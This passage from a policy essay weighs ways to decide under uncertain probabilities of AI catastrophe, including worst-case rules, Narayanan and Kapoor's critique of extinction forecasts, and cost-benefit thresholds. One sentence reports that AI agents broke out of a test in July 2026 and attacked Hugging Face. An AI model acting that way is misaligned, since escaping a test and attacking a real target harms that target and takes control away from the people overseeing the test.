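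- A rule that weights the two ends, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion, uses a mixture of the two. The system fails if the upper end gets more than 29% of the weight, since 0.29 × 15% + 0.71 × 1% is just over 5%.

The worst-case rule is attractive when a mistake would be irreversible. But applying it to plausibility would stop almost anything new, because the less anyone knows about a technology, the closer the plausibility of harm is to 100%. Lohn expects high ignorance to produce alarmingly large numbers that lead to more aggressive policy. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

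Adding worst-case probabilities can also overstate the total risk. Suppose there is a 16% chance that a system has a dangerous flaw. The flaw would be in exactly one of two components, but nobody knows which. The chance that a given component has the flaw could be anything from 0% to 16%. Adding the two worst cases gives 32%, twice the known total.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. If releasing the system is worthwhile only when the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, a company that releases it is acting as though the chance were below 5%. Under the weighted rule, a weight of 20% on the upper end gives the same decision as a probability of 3.8%, so a drafter who chooses the weight has in effect chosen a probability.

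People who refuse to settle on a single probability can also contradict themselves. Suppose someone values every bet at its worst case and puts the probability of an event between 1% and 15%. A ticket that pays €100 if the event happens is worth €1 to her, and a ticket that pays €100 if it doesn't happen is worth €85. If she prices them separately, she will sell the pair for €87, even though together they are certain to pay €100.

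This reply is convincing about the final decision, but the range is still useful. The two triplets with a probability of 25% support the same choice today, but further research is worth far more to the person who is 99.6% ignorant. A rule can require more tests when the range includes the limit and still base the final decision on the mean.

### Rules without a risk estimate

Some critics would keep estimates of existential risk out of public policy altogether. One contributor to the public consultation accompanying Schuett and colleagues' survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The fullest case for this position is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and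 that none of them works for extinction or similar disasters.

Car insurers extrapolate from similar past events, but no past event is much like extinction from AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution don't help forecasters judge whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from a theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technology and politics. Forecasters of AI extinction therefore have to rely on personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and superforecasters gave much lower figures, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

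Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions can't validate such estimates. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who consistently overestimates the probability of rare events.

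That conclusion is too strong. The number of questions is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%. Bigger errors take fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million. If she were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them happened, so when none does, her figures look doubtful. But a test on 300 ordinary rare events is weak evidence of how well she judges AI, so the objection about the lack of similar events still holds.

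They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, though employees of AI companies may have reasons to give lower estimates. Their argument about scoring rules is weaker. They think forecasters will report the high end of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds, which is the mean of her range, not its high end.

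The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on the statistics. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, and much of this argument therefore doesn't apply to a threshold that a company sets for itself. It applies more strongly once a law, such as California's, makes such thresholds enforceable.

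If no estimate is reliable, however, an estimate of nearly zero isn't reliable either. A government that allows a release because it can't calculate the risk has made a decision, and it owes a justification to the people who would bear the harm, too. Uncertainty justifies leaving the release unrestricted only with a further premise, such as that the state must always prove its case before it limits what people do. Many people accept that premise for ordinary business, but it is harder to defend when proof might not come until the catastrophe happens.

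The reply has limits as well. Governments rightly ignore countless imaginable disasters for which there is no evidence, such as the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. Treating AI differently requires a reason, and evidence about the steps towards a catastrophe is a better one than a survey of guesses. Some of that evidence has appeared since 2024. For example, agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which shows that AI systems can leave the bounds of a test and attack a real target, although it doesn't provide a probability of extinction.

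Policymakers can also look for measures that make sense across most of the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures. They note that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI. Someone still has to choose the futures, and an analyst who only counts how often an option fails gives each future equal weight.

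Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe and cost 0.01% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.02%. At least three-quarters of the tournament's AI experts and half of its superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI above that, so a government could defend the measure without deciding whose estimate is right. If the measure cost 2% as much as the catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 4%. The median AI expert, who puts the risk at 3%, would then reject it, while an expert who puts it at 12% would support it. The government would need an estimate good enough to tell 3% from 12%.
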